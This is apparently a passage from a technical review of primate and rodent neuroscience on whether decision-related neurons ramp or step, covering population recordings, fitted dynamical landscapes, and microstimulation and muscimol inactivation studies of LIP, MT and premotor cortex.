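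The inferred steps also predicted the monkey's choices better than raw spike counts did. When Latimer and colleagues aligned the trials to the inferred step times, the average firing rate no longer ramped but was flat before and after the step. They acknowledged that this result doesn't rule out ramping, since the step times came from the fitted model.

They did not rule out accumulation. They suggested that different neurons might step at different times on the same trial, so that the population as a whole would still ramp. They also suggested that neurons elsewhere might add up the evidence while LIP only reflects the result.

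### Problems with the comparison

Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps"*, objected that Latimer and colleagues did not know when the monkey was deliberating. The monkey's accuracy was no better after 1,000 milliseconds of motion than after 500, so it had probably stopped using the evidence well before the dots disappeared. In a later experiment with shorter durations, the same monkey's median decision time was about 250 milliseconds. For the original data, Shadlen and colleagues estimated that the median could have been about 310 milliseconds or as little as 70. They said the monkey might instead have been using extrema detection.

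If the monkey deliberated briefly, starting at a different moment on each trial, the firing rate would be flat, then rise or fall quickly, then be flat again. The stepping model can place that change at any time. The ramping model has to start its ramp at a fixed time, so it fits badly even if every change is a short ramp. If this objection is right, the data are also weaker evidence for either model, because a rise that takes 70 milliseconds is very hard to distinguish from a jump, and a monkey using extrema detection would not have accumulated evidence at all.

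Shadlen and colleagues also pointed to Roitman and Shadlen's response-time data. Firing on slow trials did not stay at a neutral level until the end of the decision, as it would if the neurons stepped when the monkey made up its mind. This does not rule out steps scattered through the decision, but Shadlen and colleagues also cited experiments with a sequence of shapes, which are harder to reconcile with scattered steps. Each shape gave the monkey a set amount of evidence for one target, and LIP firing changed by a graded amount after each one. If each neuron stepped only once per trial, later shapes should have had less effect, because the neuron would already have stepped on more of the trials, but the effect did not shrink. However, monkeys may decide differently when they see separate pieces of evidence than when they watch a continuous display of moving dots.

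In *Response to Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex"* (Latimer, Yates and colleagues, 2016), the original team replied that these points concerned extrapolations they had not made. They wrote that their finding was only that stepping described a majority of the spike trains better than diffusion to a bound did. This is a reasonable answer to the evidence from other tasks, but it is less convincing on the problem of start times, which affects whether the comparison was fair.

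Zylberberg and Shadlen later identified another flaw, which the 2016 comment had mentioned only briefly. The ramping model had an upper bound but no lower one. Before the upper bound, its firing rate was roughly

rate = log(1 + exp(γx))

where x is the random walk and γ sets the scale. With γ = 50 and a starting value of x = 0.5, the neuron begins at 25 spikes per second. If x drifts down by 0.02 per time step, the rate falls below one spike per second after 25 steps, and nothing stops x from falling further. But the real neurons didn't go silent when the monkey saw strong motion away from the response field. Their average firing dropped quickly and then levelled off at around 10 spikes per second, as one would expect of a losing accumulator that stops when its rival wins.

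Predicting a rate near zero greatly lowers the ramping model's likelihood if the neuron then fires. If the model predicts 0.1 spikes per second for the last half-second of a trial and the neuron fires five spikes in that time, the model gives that count a probability of about one in 400 million. A stepping model with a low level of 10 spikes per second gives it a probability of about 18%. As a result, the fitted ramping model had too shallow a drift and wrongly sent some trials to the upper bound. Mixing near-silent trials with high-rate trials makes the variance grow over time, which could explain the model's large error in variance.

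Zylberberg and Shadlen demonstrated the bias by simulating spikes from the ramping model. The comparison correctly identified ramping in 31 of 32 datasets. When they added a constant 10 spikes per second to the rates, it strongly favored stepping, although the underlying process was still diffusion. The real neurons fit this explanation. The comparison favored ramping in five of the nine neurons whose low level was under 2 spikes per second, but in only four of the other 31.

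Zylberberg and Shadlen also reanalyzed 16 neurons from the response-time experiment, 12 of which Latimer and colleagues had classified as stepping. After they randomly removed enough spikes to bring the low level down, five neurons switched to ramping and one switched to stepping, leaving eight of each. This shows that the original comparison was unreliable, but not that the neurons ramp, because Zylberberg and Shadlen altered the data and did not fit a corrected model.

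Zoltowski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons*, fitted improved models. They first allowed spiking to be more or less regular than earlier models assumed, and stepping still fitted more neurons. They then changed the ramping model so that its firing rate could level off above zero and its output rose more slowly as the underlying total grew. With those changes, ramping accounted for about as many neurons as stepping, and the result held in additional datasets.

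The fits also made ramping and stepping harder to distinguish. For many neurons, the best ramping model had a very noisy random walk. If the random increments are large enough, the walk can go from its starting level to its bound in a few time steps, which looks much like a step. So the evidence no longer favors stepping for most LIP neurons, but stepping still better describes a substantial share of them, and for others the distinction may not be meaningful.

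### Other signals in the same neurons

LIP neurons respond to visible objects in their response fields, but the debate over ramps and steps assumes that their firing rates reflect the decision and little else. Before the experiment by Meister and colleagues that supplied Latimer's data, a choice target had always been visible in the response field while the monkey decided. Meister and colleagues left the targets on during half the trials and, on the other half, turned them off 100 milliseconds before the dots appeared. Removing the targets changed firing during the decision, even though the targets had no bearing on which way the dots were moving. The same firing rate can therefore correspond to different amounts of evidence, depending on what is on the screen.

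They also recorded from neurons that earlier researchers would have screened out. Individual neurons showed varied patterns over time, some of which looked like a decision variable only after averaging across neurons. A ramp can therefore arise from averaging over different cells as well as over trials. *The Influence of Spatiotemporal Structure of Noisy Stimuli in Decision Making* also describes a dip in LIP firing just after the motion begins, which a running total would not produce by itself.

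*Sequential sensory and decision processing in posterior parietal cortex* argues that preparation for the saccade probably drives much of the ramp that precedes it. If so, the common level before the saccade might partly reflect readiness to move rather than a bound on evidence. A review, *Neural correlates and neural computations in posterior parietal cortex during perceptual decision-making*, left open whether LIP carries a pure record of accumulated evidence or a decision signal mixed with sensory and motor signals. The results from Meister and colleagues favor a mixture.

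### A decision that moves between neurons

In most of these experiments, the monkey reports its choice with its next eye movement, so the decision is hard to separate from the plan to move. *Decision formation in parietal cortex transcends a fixed frame of reference* (So and Shadlen, 2022) separated them by making monkeys look elsewhere before reporting their choice. An LIP neuron's response field moves with the eyes, so when the gaze shifts, a choice target leaves one neuron's response field and enters another's. If a single set of neurons held the running total of evidence, an eye movement during the decision should disrupt it.

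So and Shadlen recorded 832 neurons in two monkeys, many of them simultaneously. In one task, the monkey saw an 80-millisecond burst of moving dots, shifted its gaze, saw another 80-millisecond burst in the same direction, and then chose. The two bursts varied independently in strength, and the monkeys used both to choose. Some neurons, called leaders, had a choice target in their response field before the gaze shift. They fired in proportion to the strength of the first burst. As the gaze moved, the leaders stopped carrying this information. Other neurons, called supporters, began to carry it because the target was now in their response fields.

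In one version of the task, the gaze returned to the center before the second burst. The graded signal returned to the leaders, and the new evidence then changed their firing further. Because the leaders might have stored the total silently during the gap, So and Shadlen also used a version in which the gaze stayed at the new position. The second burst then affected the supporters, which had not responded to the first burst while it was on the screen but already carried information about it. Random variation in firing also passed between the groups. If a leader fired more than usual for a given stimulus before the shift, a supporter recorded at the same time tended to fire more than usual after it. The correlation was weak, but it appeared only during the periods when both neurons carried information about the decision.

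This makes it unlikely that LIP activity is only a plan for the next eye movement. Following one neuron through a decision can also mislead, because a leader's firing changes abruptly when the gaze shifts, even though the decision has not changed and other cells still carry the information. So and Shadlen could not rule out that another area holds the total and sends it to whichever LIP neurons are relevant. They think a transfer within LIP is more likely, because both groups carry the signal at the same time for a while.

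Even a perfect classification of every neuron as ramping or stepping would not show whether the neurons together accumulate evidence. If 100 neurons each jump once per trial, but at different moments, their combined firing ramps during a single decision, and the number that have jumped could serve as a running total. If they all jump together, the combined firing jumps too, and the accumulation, if there is any, must happen somewhere else. An experimenter who records the neurons one at a time, on different days, could get the same data in both cases. Distinguishing them requires recording many neurons during the same decision, as Steinemann and colleagues later did.

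## Recording whole populations during one decision

Steinemann and colleagues recorded between 54 and 203 LIP neurons at a time using Neuropixels probes, thin needles lined with thousands of electrical contacts. In total, they recorded 1,084 neurons in two monkeys over eight sessions and 17,826 trials of the response-time dots task.

Pooling neurons helps because their spiking noise partly cancels. In the earlier example, one neuron fired an average of 3.1 spikes in the first half for a smooth climb and 2.5 for a sudden jump, which were too close to tell apart on a single trial. Twenty-five such neurons with independent noise fire an average total of 78 or 63 spikes, with a standard deviation of about 8. Real neurons share some of their noise, so the gain is smaller.

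### Reducing the population to one number

Steinemann and colleagues reduced the population's activity to a single signal, S(t), using five coding directions whose weights came from different sources. All the recordings came from the right hemisphere, so S(t) should rise before choices of the left target.

| Coding direction | Source of the weights |
|---|---|
| Ramp | Regression onto a straight line that runs from −1 to +1 during each decision for the left target |
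| First principal component | The pattern across neurons that explains the most variance in average firing |
| Target neurons | Equal weights for neurons with the left target in their response field, zero for the rest |
| "What" decoder | Logistic regression that predicts the choice from activity 450 ms after motion onset |
| "When" decoder | Logistic regression that predicts whether a saccade to the left target will start within 150 ms |

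The five signals looked alike, even on single trials. A reviewer objected that the method guaranteed some of this resemblance, because the ramp direction was chosen to capture the same ramping that earlier researchers had found in target neurons. Steinemann and colleagues replied that signals with similar averages can still differ on single trials, since steps that occur at different times can average into a ramp. The "when" decoder's result is also hard to dismiss as circular. They trained the decoder only on trials that ended in a left choice, and only to predict timing, yet its signal distinguished left from right choices almost as well as the "what" decoder's did.

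Other results suggest that one fixed set of weights captures most of the decision. Between 300 and 500 milliseconds after motion onset, the "what" decoder performed nearly as well as decoders trained separately for each moment. Those separate decoders predicted the choice about as accurately as a decoder applied to simulated totals from the drift-diffusion model.

LIP activity as a whole occupies several dimensions. Its participation ratio, which measures its effective number of dimensions, averaged 4.4. Steinemann and colleagues claim only that the decision variable lies along one dimension within that activity.

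### Comparing the signal with diffusion

Steinemann and colleagues checked S(t) for the two signs of diffusion that Churchland and colleagues had looked for in single neurons: variance that grows in a straight line, and a correlation of √(s/t) between earlier and later values. Smoothing changes the second prediction. The team averaged the signal over 51-millisecond windows, which makes neighbouring samples more alike. They derived the correlation for windows centered p and q milliseconds into the process, with n milliseconds on either side of each center:

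correlation = p / √(V(p) V(q)), where V(p) = (3p + 6np − 2n − 2n²) / (3(2n + 1))

The first two windows are centered at 26 and 77 milliseconds. The simple formula predicts a correlation of 0.58 between them, and the corrected formula predicts 0.75. The corrected formula also predicts a correlation of 0.38 between the first window and the sixth, which is centered at 281 milliseconds, and 0.94 between the fifth and the sixth.

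They applied this test to the ramp signal on 5,927 trials with 0% or 3.2% coherence, using only the first 300 milliseconds of accumulation, when few decisions had ended. The correlations closely followed the predicted pattern. The variance also grew, but more slowly towards the end. Simulations showed the same slowing when the accumulated total had an upper bound and firing rates couldn't fall below zero.

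The agreement is slightly less strict than it looks, because Steinemann and colleagues used the same data to estimate the share of the variance that comes from sources such as spiking noise. Steps at scattered times can also produce these correlations. The single-trial traces seem to wander gradually instead of switching between levels, but the researchers did not fit a stepping or attractor model to them.

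### Does a later sample make an earlier one redundant?

A signal could diffuse without having anything to do with the choice, so Steinemann and colleagues used a mediation test. The test relies on the fact that a running total at 550 milliseconds already includes everything accumulated by 400 milliseconds. If S(t) is the decision variable, then once its later value is known, its earlier value should not improve predictions of the choice or the response time.

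They used trials with coherence of 6.4% or less and response times between 0.67 and 2 seconds, so that no response had begun when they took either sample. From each signal they subtracted its average for that strength and direction of motion, which left only the trial-to-trial fluctuations. They then fitted

P(left) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[β₀ + β₁S(t)]))

with a separate β₀ for each strength and direction of motion. The coefficient β₁ measures how strongly the fluctuation at time t predicts the choice. For response times, they used the correlation between S(t) and the response time on trials that ended in a left choice. Higher values of S(t) went with more left choices and faster responses, and both relationships grew stronger over time.

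Next they added the later sample to the regression:

P(left) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[β₀ + β₁*S(t) + β₂S(550 ms)]))

Mediation for choice is 1 − β₁*/β₁, where β₁ and β₁* are the earlier sample's coefficients for predicting the choice before and after controlling for the later sample. It equals 1 if the earlier sample no longer helps predict the choice once the later sample is included. For response time, mediation is 1 − (r*/r)², where r and r* are the earlier sample's correlations with response time before and after controlling for the later sample.

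If accumulation starts at 200 milliseconds, the true totals at 400 and 550 milliseconds correlate at √(200/350), or 0.76. If the later total correlates with response time at −0.40, the earlier total should correlate with response time at 0.76 × −0.40 = −0.30. The later total should fully mediate this correlation, so none should remain after controlling for it.

If half the variance of each measured sample is independent noise, the earlier sample's correlation with response time shrinks to −0.21, and −0.12 remains after controlling for the later sample. Mediation is then only 68%, even though the underlying signal is a perfect running total.

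Mediation was incomplete in the monkeys too, but it was statistically significant in 47 of 48 comparisons (three coding directions, two outcomes and eight sessions). It was similar in size to the mediation in simulations where weakly correlated, noisy neurons carried a true drift-diffusion total. Randomly reassigning the weights left little or no relationship with behaviour, and pairing each trial's neural signal with another trial's behaviour removed it.

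This is the paper's best evidence that the signal tracks what determines the choice. But the test doesn't single out drift-diffusion. An attractor network should also pass it, because its current state contains all the information about the outcome that its past states do. So would a copy of a total held in another area. Steinemann and colleagues toned down the paper's causal wording after reviewers objected to it.

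### Separate neurons for the total and the evidence

The target neurons made up only 9% to 21% of the cells in a session, but their unweighted average at 550 milliseconds accounted for the earlier predictive power of the ramp and principal-component signals nearly as well as later samples of those same signals did. Weighting the whole population gained little over averaging the target neurons.

A different group of neurons seems to carry the momentary evidence. Steinemann and colleagues had the monkeys watch moving dots without making decisions, and identified 51 neurons that preferred leftward motion and 26 that preferred rightward motion. During decisions, these motion neurons began to signal direction about 100 milliseconds after the dots appeared, roughly 100 milliseconds before the target neurons began to signal the choice. The motion neurons' firing depended on coherence but did not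 converge on a common level before the saccade. It predicted the choice weakly, and no better later in the trial than earlier, as expected if it represents evidence that has not yet been accumulated.

The target neurons might sum the output of the motion neurons within LIP. In support of this, the difference in firing between left-preferring and right-preferring motion neurons correlated with the later activity of target neurons. The correlation was below 0.1, so the difference accounts for less than 1% of the variance in that activity.

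A reviewer suggested that Steinemann and colleagues sum the motion signals over time. The sum predicted the choice increasingly well but had hardly any relationship with response time. They left both results out of the paper, explaining that reporting only the successful one would be cherry-picking. They call the idea intriguing but don't count it among their main claims.

Steinemann and colleagues also warn that a researcher could easily have missed this arrangement, because a neuron's weight in the full-population signals is a poor guide to whether it is a target neuron. They imagine a scientist who has the same recordings but has never heard of neurons with response fields for saccade targets. Principal component analysis or a choice decoder would reveal a drift-diffusion signal in the state space (the space with one axis per neuron), but not that a small, identifiable group of cells carries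 the total while another carries the evidence. They recommend using such methods to form hypotheses, then testing these on individual cells. The same caution applies to trained networks, where researchers usually have no anatomy to guide how they group the units.

### One variable and many tuning curves

A weighted sum works best when each neuron's firing changes in proportion to the decision variable. Many neurons in the dorsal premotor cortex (PMd), which helps plan reaching movements, don't behave this way, and some have firing rates that rise and then fall during a decision. In *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex*, Genkin, Shenoy and colleagues (2025) proposed that these neurons all follow one decision variable but have different tuning curves, just as neurons in the visual cortex prefer different orientations.

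Suppose x runs from 0 (undecided) to 1 (decided). Neuron A fires at 10 + 20x spikes per second and neuron B at 10 + 40x(1 − x). When x is 0, 0.5 and 1, A fires at 10, 20 and 30, while B fires at 10, 20 and 10. Plotting B's rate against A's gives an arch. If B had the same tuning as A, the plot would be a straight line, even if x changed over time in the same way.

Genkin and colleagues use "dynamics" for the way x changes over time and "geometry" for the shape that the firing rates trace. A decoder trained early in the decision would give B a positive weight, and one trained late would give it a negative weight. An analyst who confused geometry with dynamics could conclude that the coding direction had rotated, although the neurons still carried the same variable.

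To separate dynamics from geometry in real neurons, Genkin and colleagues modelled the decision variable as a ball rolling on a landscape while noise jostles it:

dx/dt = −D dΦ/dx + √(2D) ξ(t)

The potential Φ(x) is the height of the landscape, and its slope pushes x downhill. ξ(t) is white noise, and D sets its strength. Each trial starts at a value of x drawn from a distribution and ends when x reaches −1 or +1. Neuron i spikes at random, at a rate given by its own tuning curve fᵢ(x).

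The drift-diffusion model is the special case in which D is ½ and the landscape is a straight slope, Φ(x) = −2kCx. For a stepping process, the landscape would look more like a hollow, where x stays until noise pushes it over a barrier on one side or the other. Genkin and colleagues let the landscape, the starting distribution and the tuning curves take whatever shapes best explained the spikes. The landscape could differ between stimuli, but the tuning curves had to stay the same.

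### A landscape with a single barrier

The data came from two monkeys, T and O, that viewed a checkerboard of 225 red and green squares and, when ready, touched the target that matched the more common colour. The checkerboard was static, so it presented all the evidence at once rather than as a sequence of samples to add up, and any randomness in the evidence had to arise inside the brain.

In the fitted landscapes, x started near the top of an almost straight slope that led down to the correct choice. To reach the wrong choice, it had to cross a single barrier. This pattern appeared in all four stimulus conditions for 102 of 117 well-fitted neurons in monkey T and 66 of 67 in monkey O. For simultaneously recorded groups, it appeared in 9 of 11 fits and 13 of 13, respectively. Easier stimuli had steeper slopes and higher barriers, consistent with the monkeys' faster and more accurate responses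 to them.

The barrier distinguishes this mechanism from standard drift-diffusion, in which the evidence keeps pushing x towards the correct choice even as noise carries it to the wrong bound. With the barrier, once noise has carried x over the top, the landscape pulls it down into the error. Genkin and colleagues obtained the same kind of landscape when they fitted their model to simulated spikes from a standard attractor network, the type that Wong and Wang reduced to two variables.

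However, the model assumes no delay between the decision, when x reaches the boundary, and the movement of the monkey's hand. Some of the slope towards each choice could therefore reflect preparation for the reach after the decision had ended. Genkin and colleagues also analysed only the harder stimuli, because their method needs enough errors to map the side of the landscape that leads to the wrong choice.

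Two tests examined whether the neurons share one value of x on each trial or whether each neuron's value varies independently. The first compared a model with one shared variable to separate models for each neuron. The shared model explained the spikes better in monkey T and about equally well in monkey O. The second, stricter test estimated x from all the neurons except one, then used that estimate to predict the remaining neuron's spikes. In monkey T, this worked better than using the neuron's own average response. In monkey O, the advantage was not statistically significant, so the evidence for a shared variable is weaker in that monkey.

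The shared variable also predicted the monkeys' choices, although Genkin and colleagues did not use the choices to fit the model. Its median accuracy was 89.9% for monkey T and 73.2% for monkey O, compared with 68.7% and 59.2% for models of single neurons and 50% for guessing. The shared model even outperformed a logistic decoder trained on the choices, though the comparison was not quite fair because the decoder received only the first half-second of each trial.

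These figures are weak evidence about the mechanism. When Genkin and colleagues replaced the curved landscapes and tuning curves with straight lines, the model predicted spikes less well but choices equally well. The accuracy with which a model or decoder predicts choices therefore can't, alone, show whether the landscape has a barrier or a constant slope.

### The same dynamics in a different shape

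Genkin and colleagues also used artificial networks to show that the geometry of population activity does not reliably indicate its dynamics. In the standard attractor network, the neurons within each of the two competing groups share a tuning curve, so the path of a decision through the space of firing rates lies in a plane. The PMd neurons had more varied tuning. Three principal components accounted for 56.0%, 26.8% and 5.2% of the variance in their tuning curves, so a plane would not capture the path completely.

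They then built a recurrent network of 500 units with the same dynamics as the standard network but without two separate groups. Its connection matrix had rank two, so two numbers are enough to describe the recurrent input to all 500 units. Those two numbers changed over time almost exactly as the activity of the two groups did in the standard network. But the individual units had diverse responses, and their firing rates followed a path that occupied many more dimensions, as in PMd.

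Two networks can reach a decision in the same way and still look different in plots of their activity. Genkin and colleagues calculated the connection weights their network needed to copy the standard network's dynamics, rather than training it on the task. Their result shows that such a pair can exist, but not how often training would produce one.

### When the evidence stops counting

Finding out when a decider stops using new evidence requires a task in which evidence keeps arriving, which a static image doesn't provide. *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions* (Luo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which evidence arrives as separate clicks. A rat held its nose in a central port while speakers on its left and right played clicks at random times, about 40 per second in total. After 0.2 to 1 second of clicks, the rat could choose a side,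 and it received a drop of water if that side had played more clicks. Luo and colleagues recorded from 12 rats in six regions of the frontal cortex and the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex, with an average of 318 neurons per probe in each session.

They described the state of the decision by a short list of numbers, z, which changes according to

dz/dt = F(z, u) + noise

where u indicates whether a click is playing. F(z, 0) is how the state moves by itself in the gaps between clicks, and F(z, u) − F(z, 0) is the extra push from a click. They used a deep-learning method to estimate F from the spikes and click times, without assuming a drift-diffusion or attractor model.

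Two numbers were enough to describe the state. Early in a trial, the clicks pushed the state along one direction while its own dynamics were slow. Later the clicks had little effect, and the state's own dynamics moved it in a roughly perpendicular direction. Luo and colleagues also fitted a restricted version of the method that could express only existing proposals, including competing attractors and a line attractor (a row of nearly stable states that can store a running total). The unrestricted version fitted better across 27 sessions.

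The change from one regime to the other looked like commitment to a choice. A simpler model was built to estimate when this happens on single trials. In it, a single total follows drift-diffusion until it reaches a bound, then stays fixed. Each neuron has one weight before the total reaches the bound and another afterwards. A neuron with equal weights ramps, and one with zero weight before the bound appears to step, so a single process can produce both patterns from the dispute over LIP.

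The model identified a time of commitment on 34.7% of trials. The times varied widely relative to the start of the clicks and to the movement, which sometimes followed more than a second later. Luo and colleagues then measured how much clicks before and after the estimated time influenced the rat's choice. They used 9,397 trials on which commitment came at least 0.2 seconds after the clicks began and 0.2 seconds before they ended. Clicks before the estimated commitment time affected the choice, but the influence of later clicks dropped abruptly to zero. When they aligned the same analysis to the start of the clicks, the influence changed smoothly over time, with no abrupt drop.

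This analysis risks some circularity because the model used the click times to estimate the moment of commitment. That could exaggerate the influence of clicks just before that moment, but it seems less likely to erase a real influence of later clicks. Two other findings fit the same interpretation. The model detected commitment more often when the evidence was strong, and the rats were less accurate on trials where it detected none. But most trials have no estimate, so if a provisional choice reverses on one of those trials, this method can't determine whether the reversal came before or after commitment.

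### Which disagreements are real?

A similar change from deliberation to commitment may occur in LIP. In *The geometry of the neural state space of decisions*, Monsalve-Mercado and Miller analysed large LIP recordings from monkeys doing the response-time dots task. They found that activity during single decisions stayed close to a two-dimensional surface. Fast and slow decisions followed paths separated along one dimension of this surface. The paths for the two choices were at first noisy and similar, then became much less noisy and diverged sharply. The noisy stage was longest for slow decisions.

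In their circuit model, the change results from a shift from activity driven by sensory input to activity driven by the circuit itself. The model also predicted that monkeys' saccades would fall further short of the target on slower trials, and the data confirmed this.

| Study | Area and species | Stimulus | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinemann and colleagues | LIP, monkeys | Moving dots | Weighted sums and mediation | A one-dimensional signal close to drift-diffusion |
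| Monsalve-Mercado and Miller | LIP, monkeys | Moving dots | Population trajectories and a circuit model | A two-dimensional surface with two stages |
| Genkin and colleagues | PMd, monkeys | Static checkerboard | Fitted landscape and tuning curves | One variable and a single barrier |
| Luo and colleagues | Frontal cortex and striatum, rats | Clicks | Fitted dynamics with separate input effects | Two dimensions, with a switch at commitment |

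The two LIP results are compatible. Steinemann and colleagues looked for a single weighted sum of neural activity that tracks the decision, and such a sum can't show whether fast and slow decisions also differ along another dimension.

The conflict between diffusion in LIP and a barrier in PMd may also be smaller than it looks. Steinemann and colleagues tested for diffusion in the first 300 milliseconds of accumulation, with the weakest motion. An attractor network behaves much like a diffusing total before its own dynamics dominate. Genkin and colleagues fitted the entire period up to the movement, which includes the time when those dynamics would be easiest to detect.

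No one has changed the stimulus alone to test whether the static checkerboard causes the barrier. In *Single-trial latent neural population dynamics in frontal eye field during decisions*, Yoshida, Wu and colleagues (2026) recorded 244 to 392 units at a time from the frontal eye field, another area that controls saccades, while two monkeys judged a briefly shown striped patch. Single-trial activity passed smoothly through many states, which fits drift-diffusion better than stepping. So a static stimulus doesn't necessarily produce sudden steps. But Yoshida and colleagues did not report a comparison with an attractor model, so their result doesn't contradict the barrier in PMd.

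A more substantial disagreement is whether the decision moves along a line or across a surface. Genkin and colleagues argue that a single variable can trace a curved line, which looks two-dimensional to any method that assumes simple tuning. Luo and colleagues' method does assume that each neuron's firing rises or falls steadily with the state. But they report that individual trials spread out over the surface, whereas a single curved line would keep them together apart from noise. They also point out that the landscape method can't yet handle evidence that arrives over time, so nobody can use it on the clicks task to settle the question. The two studies differ in species, brain area and stimulus too, any of which could explain the disagreement.

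Other recordings suggest that even PMd activity can't be described with a single dimension. *Initial conditions combine with sensory evidence to induce decision-related dynamics* reports that PMd activity before the stimulus predicted how quickly monkeys would respond but not which option they would choose. This is hard to explain with one variable, because starting closer to one boundary should favour the corresponding choice. *Integrated neural dynamics of sensorimotor decisions and actions* reports that activity in PMd and the primary motor cortex stays on a thin surface while the monkey deliberates, then moves in a roughly perpendicular direction when it commits to a choice, much as in the rats.

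The studies also reached different conclusions about tuning. Genkin and colleagues found that curved tuning explained PMd spikes better than linear tuning. Steinemann and colleagues concluded that their LIP results supported a linear code, because a neural network, which can use curved tuning, decoded choices no better than a linear decoder in seven of eight sessions and barely better in the other. But linear models predicted choices as well as curved ones in PMd, where the tuning was curved, so equal decoding accuracy can't rule out curved tuning in LIP. A fairer test would compare how well linear and curved tuning predict LIP spikes.

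## Stimulating and silencing decision areas in the brain

Recordings alone can't show that a monkey uses its LIP activity to choose, so experimenters change the activity and check whether the choice changes. They can add activity by microstimulation, passing a weak current through an electrode so that neurons near its tip fire more. They can also remove activity, usually by injecting muscimol, a drug that silences nearby neurons for hours.

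### Adding activity in MT and LIP

In the early 1990s, Salzman and colleagues stimulated clusters of MT neurons that preferred the same direction of motion while monkeys judged which way dots were moving. The monkeys chose the neurons' preferred direction more often. Because the experiments measured only choices, the current could have added evidence to the decision or overridden it on some trials.

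Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003), in *Microstimulation of visual cortex affects the speed of perceptual decisions*, repeated the experiment in two monkeys with the response-time task. Stimulation biased choices at 15 of 20 sites, where it had the same effect on choices as adding 13.7% coherence for one monkey and 27.7% for the other. It made choices of the preferred direction almost 40 milliseconds faster and choices of the opposite direction 44 and 58 milliseconds slower. The monkeys still chose the opposite direction on about a third of stimulated trials, and the slowing of those choices is evidence against overriding, because the current should not have slowed them unless it counted as evidence against that direction.

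Hanks, Ditterich and Shadlen (2006), in *Microstimulation of macaque area LIP affects decision-making in a motion discrimination task*, stimulated 24 LIP sites in two monkeys. The neurons' response fields contained one of the choice targets but not the dots. On a random half of trials, the current ran from the start of the motion until the saccade. The monkeys chose that target more often, but the effect was equivalent to adding only 2.1% coherence for one monkey and 1.0% for the other. The effect on response times was larger. In the first monkey, choices of that target sped up by the equivalent of 4.3% coherence, and choices of the other target slowed by the equivalent of 7.7%. The current did not change the timing of simple saccades that required no decision.

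The accumulation model explains why the two areas should differ. Stimulating MT adds to the momentary evidence, so its effect builds up until the decision ends. If LIP activity represents the total, stimulating LIP raises the total by a fixed amount, which is like starting closer to one bound. At 0% coherence, if the current adds c to the evidence in MT or a to the total in LIP, the probability of choosing the favoured side is

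MT: P = 1 / (1 + exp(−2kcB))

LIP: P = ½ + a / 2B

For the one monkey with data from both areas, Hanks and colleagues found that MT stimulation was best described as an addition of 9.3% coherence, and LIP stimulation as an offset of 16.9% of the distance to the bound. The table uses both values in the model fitted to this monkey's LIP sessions.

| Stimulation, at 0% coherence | Favoured choices | Mean decision time for favoured choices |
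|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 180 ms |
| LIP (total offset by 16.9% of the bound) | 58% | 158 ms |
| MT (9.3% coherence added) | 80% | 155 ms |

MT and LIP stimulation speed up favoured choices by similar amounts, but MT stimulation affects which option is chosen more than three times as much. The model fits also supported the distinction between the areas, because they could account for MT stimulation without an offset in the accumulated total and for LIP stimulation without a change in the momentary evidence.

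However, the fixed offset is hard to reconcile with the idea that the stimulated LIP neurons sum the evidence. A circuit that holds a running total should retain any activity added to it, and the current ran throughout the decision, so its effect should have built up as the effect of steady motion does. The offset makes more sense if the total is held elsewhere, or across many more neurons than the current reached, and the stimulated cells pass on only part of it. Hanks and colleagues also could not rule out that the current travelled backwards along nerve fibres and activated other areas. *Playing the electric light orchestra*, a review of stimulation studies, identifies recording from LIP while stimulating MT as a more direct test of the model.

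### Silencing LIP

If the monkey needs the total in LIP to decide, silencing LIP should impair its decisions. Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, using two monkeys that watched seven motion pulses and answered on a cue. They first measured choice probability in MT and LIP. This is the probability of correctly telling, from a neuron's firing, which of two opposite choices the monkey made after seeing identical motion. The average was 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP, where guessing would give 0.5.

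Silencing MT impaired the monkeys far more than silencing LIP, the reverse of what one might expect from these correlations. In six sessions with muscimol in MT, the monkeys' sensitivity to motion fell by 68.5%. In 21 sessions with muscimol in LIP, it fell by 3.7%, which was not statistically significant, and there was no detectable bias. The reported statistics are compatible with a loss of up to roughly 9%. Silencing LIP also didn't make the monkeys rely more on early or late pulses. But in a separate task, where the monkeys could choose either of two remembered targets, the drug made them choose the target on the affected side less often.

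Katz and colleagues looked for signs that other neurons had taken over. They put both targets on the affected side in six more sessions, in case the other hemisphere was helping. They also tracked performance within sessions, and in 13 sessions they tested the monkeys while they were still infusing the drug. They found no clear deficit in any of these tests. However, because the monkeys had to wait for a cue before responding, the experiment could not measure decision time, which LIP stimulation had affected more than choice.

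In their main experiments, Katz and colleagues placed a choice target, not the motion stimulus, in the part of the visual field that the silenced neurons covered. Zhou and Freedman (2019) tested both arrangements and found that silencing LIP impaired decisions in each, but more when the affected region contained the stimulus the monkey was judging. *Effector-dependent neural representations of perceptual decisions independent of motor actions and sensory modalities* cites inactivation work by Freedman's group as evidence that LIP helps evaluate sensory stimuli as well as plan movements.

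Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation*, suspected that earlier experimenters had silenced too little of LIP and averaged over too many trials. They located the relevant neurons in four monkeys, then silenced about 1.5 times as much cortex as the earlier studies had. They used muscimol in three of the monkeys. In the fourth, they used a virus to give LIP neurons a receptor that reduces their firing when the animal receives the drug clozapine. Two monkeys judged moving dots, and the other two judged which of two targets had appeared first.

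All four monkeys became biased against the target on the affected side. In sessions with a clear bias, they were right on only about 60% of early trials when that target was correct, compared with 80–100% when the other target was correct. The bias mostly disappeared within about 500 trials, although recordings showed that the neurons remained silent. The bias also shrank from one muscimol session to the next. But the two monkeys tested with pieces of fruit at the end of sessions still neglected the affected side, so the recovery seems to have been specific to the trained task.

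Compensation alone does not explain the results of Katz and colleagues very well, because they found no deficit early in sessions and no sign of one that faded across sessions. The dose may matter more. Jeurissen and colleagues saw no effect the one time they injected 8 microlitres instead of their usual 20, and Katz and colleagues had injected an average of 7.4 microlitres at a similar concentration. But the 8-microlitre injection came in the monkey's fourth session, and the monkey might already have learned to compensate by then.

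Jeurissen and colleagues also suggested that Katz's conspicuous moving stimulus might have discouraged the monkeys from adding up evidence. This seems less likely, because Hyafil and colleagues found that two monkeys clearly added up evidence from a similar seven-pulse stimulus.

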